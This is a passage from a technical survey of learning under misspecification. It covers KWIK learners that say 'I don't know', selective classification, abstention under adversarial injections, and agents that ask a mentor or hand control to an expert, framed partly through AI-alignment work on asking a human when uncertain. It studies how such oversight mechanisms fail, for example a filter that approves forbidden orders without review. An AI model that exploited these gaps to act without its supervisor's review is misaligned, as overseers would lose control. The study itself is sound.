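The construction behind this lower bound shows how correct advice can be useless. The early steps form a branching tree. A policy in the class can collect the full reward on one hidden path. On every other path, the reward comes at the last step, and collecting it requires knowing the right action for each of about a billion final states. The expert knows all of these actions, so almost everywhere in the tree it rates both actions as equally good. That is correct for the expert, but the learner cannot memorize a billion final actions and gets no hint about the hidden path. The best policy in the class would earn as much as the expert and disagrees with it only in states that the policy never visits,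 so a designer who tested only that policy's behaviour would find no misspecification.

Ross and Bagnell study an agent that learns a model of how the world responds to its actions and then plans with the model. They require the class to contain a model with a small average error on the training data, but not a true model. The simplest method collects all the data first. Its weakness is that planning leads the agent to places where data are scarce and the model underestimates the cost. For example, a model trained on an expert's helicopter flights may be accurate near the expert's path, but the policy planned with it may fly the helicopter elsewhere.

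Their improved method repeats a cycle. The agent plans with its current model, collects half of its new data by running the resulting policy and half from a fixed exploration distribution, and then fits the model again. With good planning and enough rounds, the total cost exceeds that of any comparison policy by at most about

c · [γR/(1 − γ)²] · (approximation error).

Here R is the range of the cost per step, and γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of future costs with each step. The factor c measures how poorly the exploration data cover the situations that the comparison policy visits, and equals 1 when the match is perfect. The approximation error is the average L1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences in probability) between the true distribution of the next state and the best model's.

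With γ = 0.99, R = 1, an approximation error of 0.001 and perfect exploration data, the guarantee allows an extra cost of 9.9 out of a maximum possible total of 100. If c is 10, it allows 99, which rules out almost nothing. The method also finds the model's errors by running the policies that exploit them. That is fine for the simulated helicopter Ross and Bagnell used, but much less so for a real one.

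### How small errors become large

The error also grows in simpler problems, where actions have no lasting effects. In a *bandit* problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among k actions and observes a reward for each choice. To avoid trying every action, it can assume the rewards are a linear function of d known features. Suppose the best linear function is off by at most ε on every action.

*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) shows that when rewards are within ε of a linear function of d features, a learner can find an action within about ε√d of the best by testing slightly more than d actions, up to a constant factor. Guaranteeing an error close to ε may require testing nearly all of them. The proof uses the fact that a high-dimensional space contains a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions. If each action has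 one of these directions as its features, then for every action there is a linear function that equals 1 on that action and nearly 0 on all the others. The rewards are therefore within ε of linear when any single action has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0, and that action can't be identified from the features. With a million actions, an error of 0.1 and about 11,000 features, the learner needs half a million tests on average to find it.

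A learner that only predicts does not have this problem. Lattimore and colleagues point out that if new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, the expected squared error after n examples is of order d/n + ε², with no d multiplying the ε². This expected error is an average over that distribution, while the performance of a learner that picks the best-looking action depends on the worst error anywhere.

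In reinforcement learning, the number of steps amplifies the error further. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) considers linear functions of d features that approximate the long-run value of every action under every policy. An approximation error of order √(H/d), where H is the number of steps in an episode, is enough to make the required number of episodes grow exponentially with H, even if the agent knows how the world responds to its actions and only the rewards are unknown. For a learner with a simulator, Lattimore and colleagues guarantee a policy whose shortfall is of order ε√d/(1 − γ)², where ε is the approximation error and γ is the discount factor. With ε = 0.001, d = 100 and γ = 0.99, this is 100, the most that any policy could earn if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

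These are worst cases, and there is some debate about how typical they are. *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds* (2019) objects that the features in the hard example are uninformative, although they can approximate the rewards accurately. Du and colleagues had already argued that almost all ways of extracting features lead to a hard problem in their construction.

The behavior that makes an algorithm efficient when its model is correct can make it fail when the model is wrong. *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (2017) considers any algorithm with the best possible regret on truly linear problems. Such an algorithm must quickly stop trying actions that the linear model rates as poor. If the model is wrong about a single action and that action is the best, the algorithm hardly ever tries it, and its regret grows linearly with time.

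Several researchers have found conditions under which a learner can still achieve low regret when its linear model is wrong. Liu, Yin and Wang (2023), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability*, allow large errors on bad actions as long as the error on each action is at most proportional to how far that action falls short of the best. An unmodified standard algorithm then has regret of order √T over T rounds. Banerjee and Gopalan, in *Bad Values but Good Behavior*, give other conditions under which standard algorithms succeed despite arbitrarily large errors. If the only limit is on the largest error, *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023) puts the largest tolerable error at roughly the gap between the best and second-best actions divided by √d, where d is the number of features. With a gap of 0.1 and 100 features, the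 linear model would have to be accurate to about 0.01.

All of these are still assumptions about the truth, though weaker than realizability. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) concludes that a designer who knows only that the model is wrong, with no limit on how wrong, effectively has no structural knowledge of the problem.

### Criteria without a true hypothesis

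Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues proposed in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, without using complete hypotheses about the world. The probabilities act as prices in a market, where a share in a statement pays 1 if the statement turns out to be true. *Traders* are polynomial-time programs that buy and sell these shares. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

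A trader that notices the market keeps underpricing a certain kind of statement can make money from this pattern alone, without a complete model of the world, so the prices must eventually be corrected. The criterion therefore requires good predictions wherever some efficient program can spot an error. No trader has to be right about everything else, and similarly, neither do the hypotheses in Kosoy and Pathak's robust bandits.

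In 2023 Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer extended the idea to decisions with their *bounded rational inductive agents*. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing it and may reject it only if the rewards fall short of the promises. The agent's expectations must also not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. None of the hypotheses has to describe the environment.

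Both criteria concern only the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on any finite number of days does not affect whether a market satisfies the criterion, because a trader can gain only a finite amount from those days. The price of "this order will bankrupt the company" could therefore be zero for the first million days, and the market would still satisfy the criterion. Without a bound on how long such errors can last, there is no safety guarantee for any particular day.

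The inductive agents have a further problem with traps, because they learn by testing hypotheses. Suppose a hypothesis predicts a large profit from an order that would ruin the company. If the agent expects less from every other option, it may have to place the order to find out that the prediction is false.

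## How can a learner that may say "I don't know" avoid every error, and what breaks this?

A filter with low regret can still approve a single order that bankrupts the company. In 2008, Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh proposed a stricter framework called KWIK, for "knows what it knows", and Alexander Strehl joined them for a longer journal version. A KWIK learner may answer "I don't know", written ⊥, but every prediction it makes must be accurate.

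### The protocol

The learner knows its hypothesis class H, an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ. The environment, which supplies the inputs and labels, picks a target function h* from H. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The environment picks an input x, possibly one chosen to cause trouble.
2. The learner outputs either a prediction or ⊥.
3. If it predicts, the prediction must be within ε of h*(x), and the learner sees no label. A single prediction outside this range makes the whole run a failure.
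4. If it outputs ⊥, it sees the correct output, possibly with noise.

A KWIK learner fails with probability at most δ, and the number of times it abstains is bounded, ideally by a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes KWIK as roughly the case where a wrong prediction has infinite loss and an abstention has finite loss.

Li and colleagues require accurate predictions only if the target is in the hypothesis class H, but they limit abstentions whether or not it is. A learner whose class omits the target must therefore eventually stop saying "I don't know", and after that nothing limits its errors.

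### Predicting only when the hypotheses agree

For a finite class and labels without noise, the *enumeration algorithm* avoids every error. It keeps a list of the hypotheses that fit every label so far and computes each one's prediction for the new input. If they all agree, it gives their common answer, which must be right because the target is on the list. If they disagree, it outputs ⊥, sees the label and deletes every hypothesis that got it wrong. Each abstention deletes at least one hypothesis and never the target, so the learner abstains at most |H| − 1 times.

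In an example from Li and colleagues, one regular at a bar starts a fight whenever they are there, unless another particular regular is there to keep the peace. The owner wants to predict fights but doesn't know who these two people are. Twenty regulars can form about a million different groups, but there are only 380 ways to choose the two people, so the owner needs to say "I don't know" at most 379 times.

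Some infinite classes are even easier. Suppose the cost of a stretch of road is a weighted sum of three known features, with unknown weights. If a stretch with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with features (1, 0, 0) costs 1, a stretch with features (0, 1, 1) must cost 2, because its features are the difference between those of the other two. The cost of (0, 0, 1) is still undetermined, so the learner abstains. It abstains only when the new input is not a linear combination of the labelled ones, which can happen at most n times with n features. Li and colleagues contrast this with a learner that fits weights to the data. The weights (1, 1, 1) fit both observations, and a learner that relies on them keeps taking a route that costs 13 and never finds out that another costs 12.

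Noise makes this much slower. For noisy linear functions, Li and colleagues' limit on abstentions is of order n³/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors. With ten features (n = 10) and an accuracy of ε = 0.1, that is about 10 million abstentions, compared with 10 without noise.

### What certainty costs

A KWIK learner becomes an ordinary online learner if it guesses whenever it would have abstained. It then makes no more mistakes than it would have made abstentions. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) therefore calls KWIK a strict restriction of the ordinary setting. Converting an ordinary online learner into a KWIK learner can require far more abstentions than the original learner made mistakes.

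With the thousand price limits, an ordinary learner makes at most nine mistakes, but a KWIK learner may have to abstain 999 times. An opponent can present an order for $1,000, then one for $999, and so on. If the supervisor forbids them all, each verdict rules out only one limit. If prices and limits can be any real numbers, the abstentions may never end. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) notes that a learner that may abstain cannot learn even intervals on a line when an opponent picks every input.

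The gap is larger still for *conjunctions*, rules that require certain yes-or-no features to have certain values, such as "allow the order if the supplier is registered and the order is not urgent". With n features there are 2n possible conditions. An ordinary learner starts with all of them on its list and answers "no" unless the input meets every condition on the list. When it wrongly rejects an input, it removes the conditions that the input fails. The first mistake removes n conditions, because every input fails one of the two conditions on each feature, and each later mistake removes at least one more. The learner therefore makes at most n + 1 mistakes.

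Now suppose a KWIK learner gets one new input after another and the label is always "no". For each new input, a conjunction that accepts only that input fits all the earlier labels, and so does a conjunction that accepts only some other input still to come. The learner must abstain until a single input is left, which is 2^n − 1 times. With 20 features, the ordinary learner makes at most 21 mistakes and the KWIK learner may abstain 1,048,575 times. (Li and colleagues' 2008 paper gave a weaker lower bound, of order 2^(n/2).)

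The ordinary learner's mistakes here are all wrong rejections, because its list always includes the true conditions. A filter of this kind would never approve a forbidden order and would block at most 21 harmless ones, provided that someone objects each time it blocks one. When only one kind of error is dangerous, avoiding just that kind can be far easier than KWIK learning. But this guarantee also depends on realizability. Suppose the supervisor allows any order that is small or from a registered supplier. A small order from an unregistered supplier removes the condition "registered", a large order from a registered one removes "small", and the filter may end up approving everything.

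Allowing a few errors also reduces the number of abstentions needed. *Online Learning with Abstention* mentions a relaxed version of KWIK, published by Sayedi and colleagues in 2010, that permits a fixed number of errors. If the filter may make one mistake and finds out when it does, 43 abstentions are enough for the thousand price limits. It predicts with the majority when few limits disagree, because a mistake would leave only those few as candidates. When many disagree, it abstains, and either verdict rules out many limits. Whether one mistake is acceptable depends on how much harm it could do.

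### An error that no label corrects

A small example shows what happens without realizability. The inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 10, and the ten hypotheses are thresholds, where threshold c labels an input 1 if it is at least c and 0 otherwise. The true labels follow threshold 4, except that 9 is labelled 0. The best hypothesis, threshold 4, is therefore wrong only on 9.

Suppose the first input is 3. Thresholds 1 to 3 predict 1 and the rest predict 0, so the learner abstains, sees the label 0 and deletes thresholds 1 to 3. The next input is 4. Only threshold 4 predicts 1, so the learner abstains again, sees the label 1 and deletes all the others. It has abstained twice, well within the limit of nine, and with only threshold 4 left it will never abstain again. When the input is 9, it wrongly predicts 1. It sees labels only after abstaining, so it repeats the error every time 9 appears.

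The learner does worse if 9 comes first, because its label rules out thresholds 1 to 9, including the best one. Only threshold 10 is left, and it is wrong on 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, so after one accurate label the learner will be wrong on half of all inputs forever.

Li and colleagues point out that the enumeration algorithm can sometimes detect that the target is outside its class, because no hypothesis is left. This never happens with yes-or-no labels, because the learner sees a label only when the remaining hypotheses disagree, so at least one of them fits whichever label arrives. It can happen with numerical labels, for instance if the remaining hypotheses predict costs of $3 and $5 and the actual cost is $4.

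The order filter can fail more dangerously. The supervisor forbids orders above $200 unless they come from a registered supplier, but the filter's hypotheses are all price limits. If the first order is for $900 from a registered supplier, the filter abstains and the supervisor allows the order. This rules out every limit below $900, so the filter now approves all orders up to $900, from any supplier, without the supervisor's review. It could let through nearly all the orders that the supervisor would forbid.

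### Inductive ambiguity identification

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI alignment, took an interest in KWIK because of its unusually strong guarantee. MIRI's 2016 research agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, looks for guarantees such as "zero significant mistakes" after a certain period, and cites KWIK as a precedent. One of its eight topics is *inductive ambiguity identification*, which aims to train a system to recognise when its data do not settle how to classify a new case, and to ask a person only then.

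A well-known parable illustrates the problem. An army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, but every photograph of a Soviet tank was taken on a sunny day and every photograph of an American tank on a cloudy day, so the network learns to detect brightness. A KWIK learner with one hypothesis based on tank type and another based on brightness would output ⊥ ("I don't know") for an American tank in sunshine, because the two hypotheses disagree, and a person could then supply the label.

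Taylor and colleagues explain why other methods fall short. *Conformal prediction*, for example, outputs a set of labels that contains the right one about 95% of the time, which is too weak if a single error could be highly undesirable. It also needs an assumption only slightly weaker than i.i.d. data. That assumption would fail if the Soviets learned about the system and disguised their tanks, because the new photographs would no longer resemble the old ones. KWIK allows for this because its guarantee holds for any sequence of inputs.

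Jessica Taylor and colleagues see two obstacles to using KWIK in highly capable systems. The first is that efficient KWIK learners exist only for simple classes, such as small finite ones and linear functions of a few variables. The second is what they call KWIK's "strong realizability assumption". The true hypothesis may be too large for the learner to represent, since, as Taylor put it in the MIRI talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, "your hypotheses need to fit in your head". Even in a narrow task like classifying tanks, a designer may leave out the right hypothesis. Suppose the class has one hypothesis about brightness and one about the colour of the sky, but none about tanks. Both classify an American tank in sunshine as Soviet, so the learner doesn't output "I don't know". A KWIK learner detects ambiguity only when its hypotheses disagree, and Taylor and colleagues want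 a learner that also flags its predictions when none of its hypotheses can model the situation.

Taylor's talk also describes a Bayesian variant. The learner has a prior Q over functions from inputs to labels, while the true function comes from an unknown, better prior P. The learner should do almost as well, on average over P, as if it had known P. To make this feasible, Taylor assumes that for some number k, Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k for every function f, so Q is a mixture containing P with weight 1/k. The probability of any event under P is then at most k times its probability under Q. If k is 1,000 and the designers accept a 1% risk that the system ever causes a disaster, they need a policy whose risk under Q is at most 0.001%.

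This allows the prior weights to be badly wrong but still assumes realizability. If Q gives a function zero probability, then under the assumption P must too, so the truth can't be a function the learner has left out. Taylor reported only initial results, which suggested that a learner can do fairly well and avoid catastrophic behaviour in at least some settings.

### A KWIK learner for sequences

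*Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2018) gives a complete Bayesian algorithm of the KWIK type. The learner predicts a sequence one symbol at a time, using a Bayesian mixture of K hypotheses with equal prior weights, and sees every symbol whether or not it abstained. The mixture's total expected error is small, but the learner can't compute its error at a given step without knowing the truth, so it needs a way to decide when to trust the forecast.

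The learner calls a hypothesis plausible if the probability it assigns to the sequence so far has never fallen below δ times the mixture's. If the truth is one of the K hypotheses, it stays plausible forever with probability at least 1 − δ, because for a sequence drawn from the truth, the chance that the mixture's probability ever reaches 1/δ times the truth's is at most δ. At each step, the learner gives the mixture's forecast if every plausible hypothesis's forecast is within ε of it, and otherwise abstains. As long as the truth is plausible, every forecast the learner gives is therefore within ε of the truth's.

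Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag measure the distance between the two forecasts by the squared *Hellinger distance*, the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of their probabilities. With ε = 0.01, no probability in the forecast is off by more than 0.1. The number of abstentions is at most of order (K/ε) ln(K/δ). For K = 1,000 and δ = 1%, that is about 1.2 million, ignoring constants. Yet the mixture's total expected error is at most ln K, or 6.9, so it is off by more than 0.01 on at most about 690 steps on average. Nearly all of the abstentions occur because the learner can't tell which steps those are. The worst case arises only if hypotheses disagree with the mixture one at a time, so many problems should need far fewer abstentions.

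This learner can still fail under misspecification, even though it sees every symbol. In the earlier example of the alternating supervisor, the 60% and 40% hypotheses do equally well over every pair of orders, so neither ever becomes implausible. The largest distance from the mixture's forecast to either hypothesis is always between 0.010 and 0.015. With ε = 0.02, the learner never abstains and every forecast is off by about 0.6, thirty times ε. With ε = 0.01, it abstains on every order forever, which breaks the limit on abstentions, because the proof of that limit also assumes that one of the hypotheses is true.

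### Allowing for approximation error

Li and colleagues ended their 2008 paper by asking how to adapt KWIK to targets outside the class. Szita and Szepesvári (2011) answered in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* with a version that permits a nonzero approximation error. The learner can then no longer achieve arbitrary accuracy.

Let D be the approximation error in its strictest sense, the largest gap on any input between the truth and the best hypothesis. Suppose a learner predicts the final cost of an order, and its designer knows that some hypothesis in a finite class H is always within D = $5 of that cost. The learner keeps every hypothesis that has been within $5 of all the costs it has seen. If the remaining predictions for a new order span more than $10, it abstains. The actual cost is then more than $5 from at least one end of the span, so the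 learner discards at least one hypothesis each time it abstains. It therefore abstains at most |H| − 1 times, as before. If the predictions span $10 or less, it predicts the midpoint. The best hypothesis is within $5 of the midpoint and the truth is within $5 of the best hypothesis, so the error is at most $10, or 2D.

In general, no learner can guarantee an error below 2D. Suppose D is $5, one hypothesis predicts that every order costs $95, another predicts $105, and every order so far has cost exactly $100. Either hypothesis could still be within $5 of the truth. If the first is, the next order could cost $90, and if the second is, it could cost $110, so any prediction may be off by $10 or more. Abstaining doesn't help, because the order may cost $100 again, which would leave both hypotheses possible.

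With yes-or-no labels, this kind of guarantee rules out no errors. In the threshold example, the best hypothesis is completely wrong on 9, so D = 1. The guarantee then allows an error of 2, but even a completely wrong answer has an error of only 1. The designer also has to know D. If the filter's designer assumes D is $5 and it is actually $8, the learner may delete the best hypothesis, as it did after seeing the label for 9.

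Szita and Szepesvári find that learning can be substantially slower in the agnostic version, even for simple problems. According to Taylor and colleagues, the number of labels can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions when the hypotheses are linear. The cause is the same geometry that makes misspecified bandits hard. In a space of 400 features, there are at least 72 billion directions with the cosine of the angle between any two lying between −1/2 and 1/2. Suppose these are the inputs and every label so far has been 0. For the next direction, some linear function equals 2D there and is between −D and D on all the others. The truth could then be 3D or −3D on this input and 0 on all the others, and still be within D of a linear function. A learner that has to be accurate to better than 3D must abstain, see another 0 and face the same problem with the next direction, 72 billion times.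 With D = 0 and no noise, 400 abstentions would be enough.

Much of the interest in KWIK comes from reinforcement learning, where the learner predicts how the world will respond to each action. *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression* (2012) describes the standard construction, in which the agent plans as if any action the model abstains on led to very high reward, so it tries that action and observes the result. The number of abstentions is limited, so with high probability the agent takes only a polynomial number of clearly suboptimal actions. Szita and Szepesvári prove that an efficient agnostic KWIK learner also yields an efficient reinforcement learning algorithm, though only an approximate one. The model's remaining errors still add up over time, as in Ross and Bagnell's bound.

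This construction also changes what happens after an abstention. When a filter outputs ⊥, a person looks at the order before anyone places it, whereas an agent whose model outputs ⊥ takes the action to get the label. An efficient agent does this only a limited number of times, but one of those actions may lead into a trap, even if realizability holds.

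## Can abstaining or asking for help be safe when no hypothesis is exact?

KWIK learners abstain so often because an adversary may choose every input. A learner can abstain far less often if the inputs come from one fixed distribution or if a mentor can help. The question is how reliable its predictions are when the hypothesis class doesn't contain the truth.

### Selective classification

In 2010, Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener studied *selective classification*, in which a learner trains on m labelled examples and then accepts or rejects new inputs from the same distribution. Like the enumeration algorithm, their method predicts only where all hypotheses that fit the labels agree, so under realizability it makes no errors on the inputs it accepts.

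With price limits, this filter abstains only on orders priced between the highest order it has seen allowed and the lowest it has seen forbidden. A new order falls into that gap only if it is the highest allowed or the lowest forbidden of all m + 1 orders, which has a probability of at most 2/(m + 1), or 0.2% after 999 verdicts. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* explains that no learner certain to avoid errors under every distribution can classify an input on which this one abstains. Such caution can be useless, though. In one of the survey's examples, a straight line separates the points on two arcs, but the learner abstains with probability 1 however many labeled points it has seen.

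If no hypothesis is exact, a learner that keeps only hypotheses that fit all the data may have none left. In 2011, Wiener and El-Yaniv therefore proposed keeping every hypothesis whose training error is within some margin of the lowest. The margin is wide enough to include the best hypothesis with high probability. For the price limits and a failure probability of 1%, the margin is 24 percentage points after 10,000 verdicts and 2.7 after a million. To decide whether to accept an input, the learner labels it with the hypothesis that has the lowest training error, then looks for the best hypothesis that gives it the opposite label. If that second hypothesis's training error is within the margin, the learner abstains.

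In *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient*, Gelbhart and El-Yaniv (2017) call a learner that can abstain *pointwise-competitive* if it gives the same answer as the best hypothesis in the class on every input it accepts. Under realizability, such a learner makes no errors on the inputs it accepts. Without realizability, it can give the same wrong answer as the best hypothesis.

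Suppose the supervisor forbids all orders above $200 and any order from a sanctioned company. At every price, one order in a thousand comes from such a company. The best price limit is still $200. If at least 3% of orders cost between $50 and $200, every limit that the filter keeps after a million verdicts will almost certainly allow a $50 order. The filter will then approve $50 orders from sanctioned companies without asking anyone. More verdicts only shorten its list of limits, so it will abstain less.

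Abstaining can raise the error rate on the inputs the learner accepts. Suppose the best rule errs on 10% of inputs. If the learner rejects 20% of inputs, all of which the rule would have got right, the error rate on the rest is 12.5%. *Distribution-Specific Agnostic Conditional Classification With Halfspaces* (2025) notes that these agnostic methods do not guarantee an error rate on accepted inputs close to the lowest achievable.

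### When the inputs change

Selective classification also assumes that new inputs resemble the old ones. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) drops this assumption. The learner has labelled examples from an old distribution and unlabelled examples from a new one, which an adversary may have chosen. An algorithm called Rejectron trains a rule h on the labelled examples. It then searches the class for another rule that agrees with h on the old examples but disagrees with it on many of the new ones, and rejects every input on which the two differ. It repeats this until it finds no more such rules.

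The proof works only if the true rule is in the class. In that case, if h were wrong on many of the new inputs still accepted, the true rule would be a rival and the search would continue. Suppose the class is price limits and there are a million old orders and a million new ones. Then, with probability 99%, the filter errs on at most 2.2% of new orders and rejects at most 1.1% of orders like the old ones. If the new orders look nothing like the old, it may have to reject nearly all of them.

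If the truth is outside the class, there may be no rival hypothesis. Suppose none of the old orders came from sanctioned companies, and the new ones are all $50 orders from such companies. If the supervisor has allowed some more expensive orders, every price limit that fits the old verdicts also allows the new ones, so the filter rejects nothing and is wrong every time.

Goldwasser and colleagues' agnostic version rules this case out by assuming that some rule in the class errs on at most a known fraction η of the old inputs and of the new ones. Even then, no learner can guarantee error and rejection rates below the order of √η, and √η is 10% when η is 1%.

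An example shows where the square root comes from. Ten suppliers each placed 1% of the old orders and place 10% of the new ones. The supervisor used to allow all their orders but may now forbid those from one supplier. For each supplier, the class contains a rule that forbids only that supplier's orders. Each of these rules was wrong on 1% of the old orders, so any of them could be exactly right about the new ones. If the filter trusts all ten suppliers, it may be wrong on 10% of new orders, which is the square root of 1%. If it rejects all ten, it rejects 10% of orders like the old ones.

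A learner can reduce its error by rejecting more inputs. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) shows how to turn a method that can only accept or reject a whole batch of new inputs into one that rejects them individually. If λ measures how badly the best rule does on the old and new distributions, rejecting a share η of inputs from the old distribution gives an error of order λ/η. (The designer chooses this η, unlike the one above.) The old and new labels must still be related in some way. For this reason, according to *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024), the case where an adversary picks the individual test inputs is mainly interesting under realizability.

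### Adversarial inputs in a stream

A filter in use sees orders one at a time and has no batch of new ones to study in advance. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) models a stream of inputs from a fixed distribution into which an adversary can insert any number of others. The learner never finds out which inputs the adversary inserted. It is penalized for mistakes on any input, but for abstentions only on inputs from the distribution. All labels, including those of inserted inputs, follow one rule in the class.

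A learner that knows the distribution of genuine inputs can make few mistakes and rarely abstain on those inputs. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes a learner that measures how much uncertainty each possible label would leave about the true rule. It abstains if both labels would leave a lot. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave more, so every mistake removes a fixed share of the uncertainty. Over a million orders, a filter that uses price limits makes at most 48 mistakes and, on average, abstains on at most two genuine orders. These bounds hold even if the limits can be any real numbers, in which case a KWIK learner might abstain forever.

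If the learner does not know the distribution, the total number of mistakes and wrongful abstentions is much higher. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, prove that for some very simple classes this total must be at least on the order of √T over T rounds. In their construction with a million rounds, the stream consists of about a thousand blocks, only one of which is genuine. Each input in a block has about a one in a thousand chance of being an exception to the usual label. If the learner predicts, it may miss an exception, and if it abstains, there is about the same chance that the block is genuine and the abstention is wrongful. Blanchard and colleagues give a learner that matches this rate when the adversary fixes the inserted inputs in advance.

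These results all fail if no rule in the class fits the labels exactly, because a learner that discards every rule a label contradicts may discard the best one. Heinzler (2025), in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, takes a first step beyond them with a learner for thresholds when each label is flipped at random with a fixed probability, which is noise rather than misspecification.

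Montasser gave the first general guarantee for arbitrary labels in November 2026. His learner uses *brackets*, pairs of rules where one answers "yes" whenever the other does. A bracket predicts where its two rules agree and abstains elsewhere. If some hypothesis always lies between the two rules, the bracket makes a mistake only where that hypothesis does too. The learner builds brackets that rarely abstain on the inputs it has seen, picks among them at random and gives less weight to those that make mistakes. Over T rounds, it can limit both its wrongful abstentions and the number of mistakes it makes beyond the best hypothesis's total to the order of T^(2/3), ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the class. For a million rounds, that is about 10,000 of each.

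This guarantee is still agnostic, and the adversary can make even the best hypothesis inaccurate. Suppose an attacker matches every genuine order with one from a sanctioned company at the same price, and the supervisor allows all the genuine orders. Every price limit is then wrong on half of all orders. The filter could abstain on the attacker's orders without penalty, but the bound would still hold if it approved all of them.

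### Handing over control

When an agent acts over many steps, one wrong action can lead to situations the demonstrations never covered. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) study an imitator that can stop or hand control to an expert when it enters a changed environment. It has the expert's states and actions from the old environment, but only the states from the new one. The imitator compares its policy with a small set of "validators", other policies that also fit the demonstrations, and stops as soon as one of them disagrees.

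If the expert's policy is in the class, the imitator rarely stops in the old environment and does nearly as well as the expert in the new one until it stops. For deterministic policies, Goel, Pei and Wang also cover experts outside the class. They define Δ as the probability that the class's best policy departs from the expert at least once in an episode, in whichever environment this is more likely. With plenty of data, the stopping rate and the regret (as a fraction of the largest possible cost) are at most of order √Δ. If the best policy has a 0.1% chance of departing from the expert at each of 100 steps, Δ is about 9.5% and √Δ about 31%.

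Their experiments also show that a handover can come too late. In a simulation of a two-legged walker with weakened motors, handing over to the expert closed 51% of the performance gap between the imitator and the expert. After a single shove at the start of the episode, handing over closed none of the gap, because the later states looked like those in the demonstrations. The theory assumes that the expert can take over at any time without penalty.

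### Asking a mentor where there are traps

A mentor can solve the "Heaven or Hell" problem if the agent asks before it acts. Several theorems show that an agent can learn this way despite traps, while asking less and less often:

| Learner | Guarantee | Requests for help | What the class must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegative reinforcement learning | Average regret goes to zero as the horizon grows | A vanishing share of steps | The environment |
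| Pessimistic agent | Probably never causes certain unprecedented events; eventually does at least as well as the mentor | Probability of asking goes to zero | The environment |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | Total regret, in terms of the chance of avoiding catastrophe, goes to zero as the horizon grows | A vanishing share of rounds | The mentor's policy |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | Regret grows more slowly than time, even with irreversible actions | Number grows more slowly than time | The mentor's policy |

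Vanessa Kosoy proposed *delegative reinforcement learning* in 2019. The agent has a finite list of possible environments, each with finitely many states and actions. It samples one from its posterior and plans for it, but lets an adviser act whenever it can't rule out that its own next action leads into a trap. The adviser must never enter a trap and must choose an optimal action with at least some fixed probability. The adviser can therefore be much worse than the agent eventually becomes.

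Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter's pessimistic agent (2020) keeps enough of its most probable world models to cover a chosen share of the posterior probability. It judges each plan by the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts. Suppose a company's bank account has never been emptied. For each model, a rich enough class contains a twin that makes the same predictions until the account is empty and predicts zero reward from then on, so the data so far can't distinguish the two. If the agent keeps enough models, they include the twin of the true one, and the agent avoids plans that would empty the account. A mentor provides the exploration that such a cautious agent would never do by itself.

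Both agents depend on a model that correctly predicts what their actions will do. If an unsafe action is safe in every environment on Kosoy's list, the agent takes it without asking. Pessimism does not help either if none of the models predicts that a certain order will empty the account, even if they all assign an empty account a very low value.

Plaut and colleagues assume that an action the mentor takes in one situation is nearly as good in similar situations, and they do not require a model of the environment. This assumption is not enough by itself, because they prove in their 2024 paper that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent either asks for help in a constant share of rounds or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They therefore also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense. The agent learns to predict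 the mentor's action, follows its prediction only if the mentor has taken the same action in a similar situation, and otherwise asks for help.

If the mentor's policy is outside the class, the check for similar situations still limits the risk in each round, but the total risk can become large. Suppose the check ensures that a wrongly predicted action adds at most 0.01 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe in that round. If the policy is in the class and the agent predicts wrongly in only 50 of 10,000 rounds, these errors add at most 0.5 percentage points in total. If the policy is outside the class, the agent might predict wrongly in every round, and the risk of catastrophe could reach 63%.

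The check can also require a very large number of requests for help. If there are ten features that range from 0 to 1, and situations count as similar only when no feature differs by more than 0.1, the agent might need ten billion requests before every situation has a precedent. The check also relies on the right features. If the features include an order's price but not its supplier, a $50 order from a sanctioned company looks identical to the harmless ones that the mentor has approved.

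*Learning When Not to Learn*, by Sarah Liaw and Benjamin Plaut, considers an agent that has no mentor and can only act or abstain. Abstaining earns zero reward, while acting can do unlimited harm. Its guarantee of slowly growing regret doesn't need a class of policies. It does require inputs to be drawn independently from a fixed distribution and similar inputs to have similar rewards, so a trap that closely resembles a safe situation would violate its assumptions.

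### Conformal prediction

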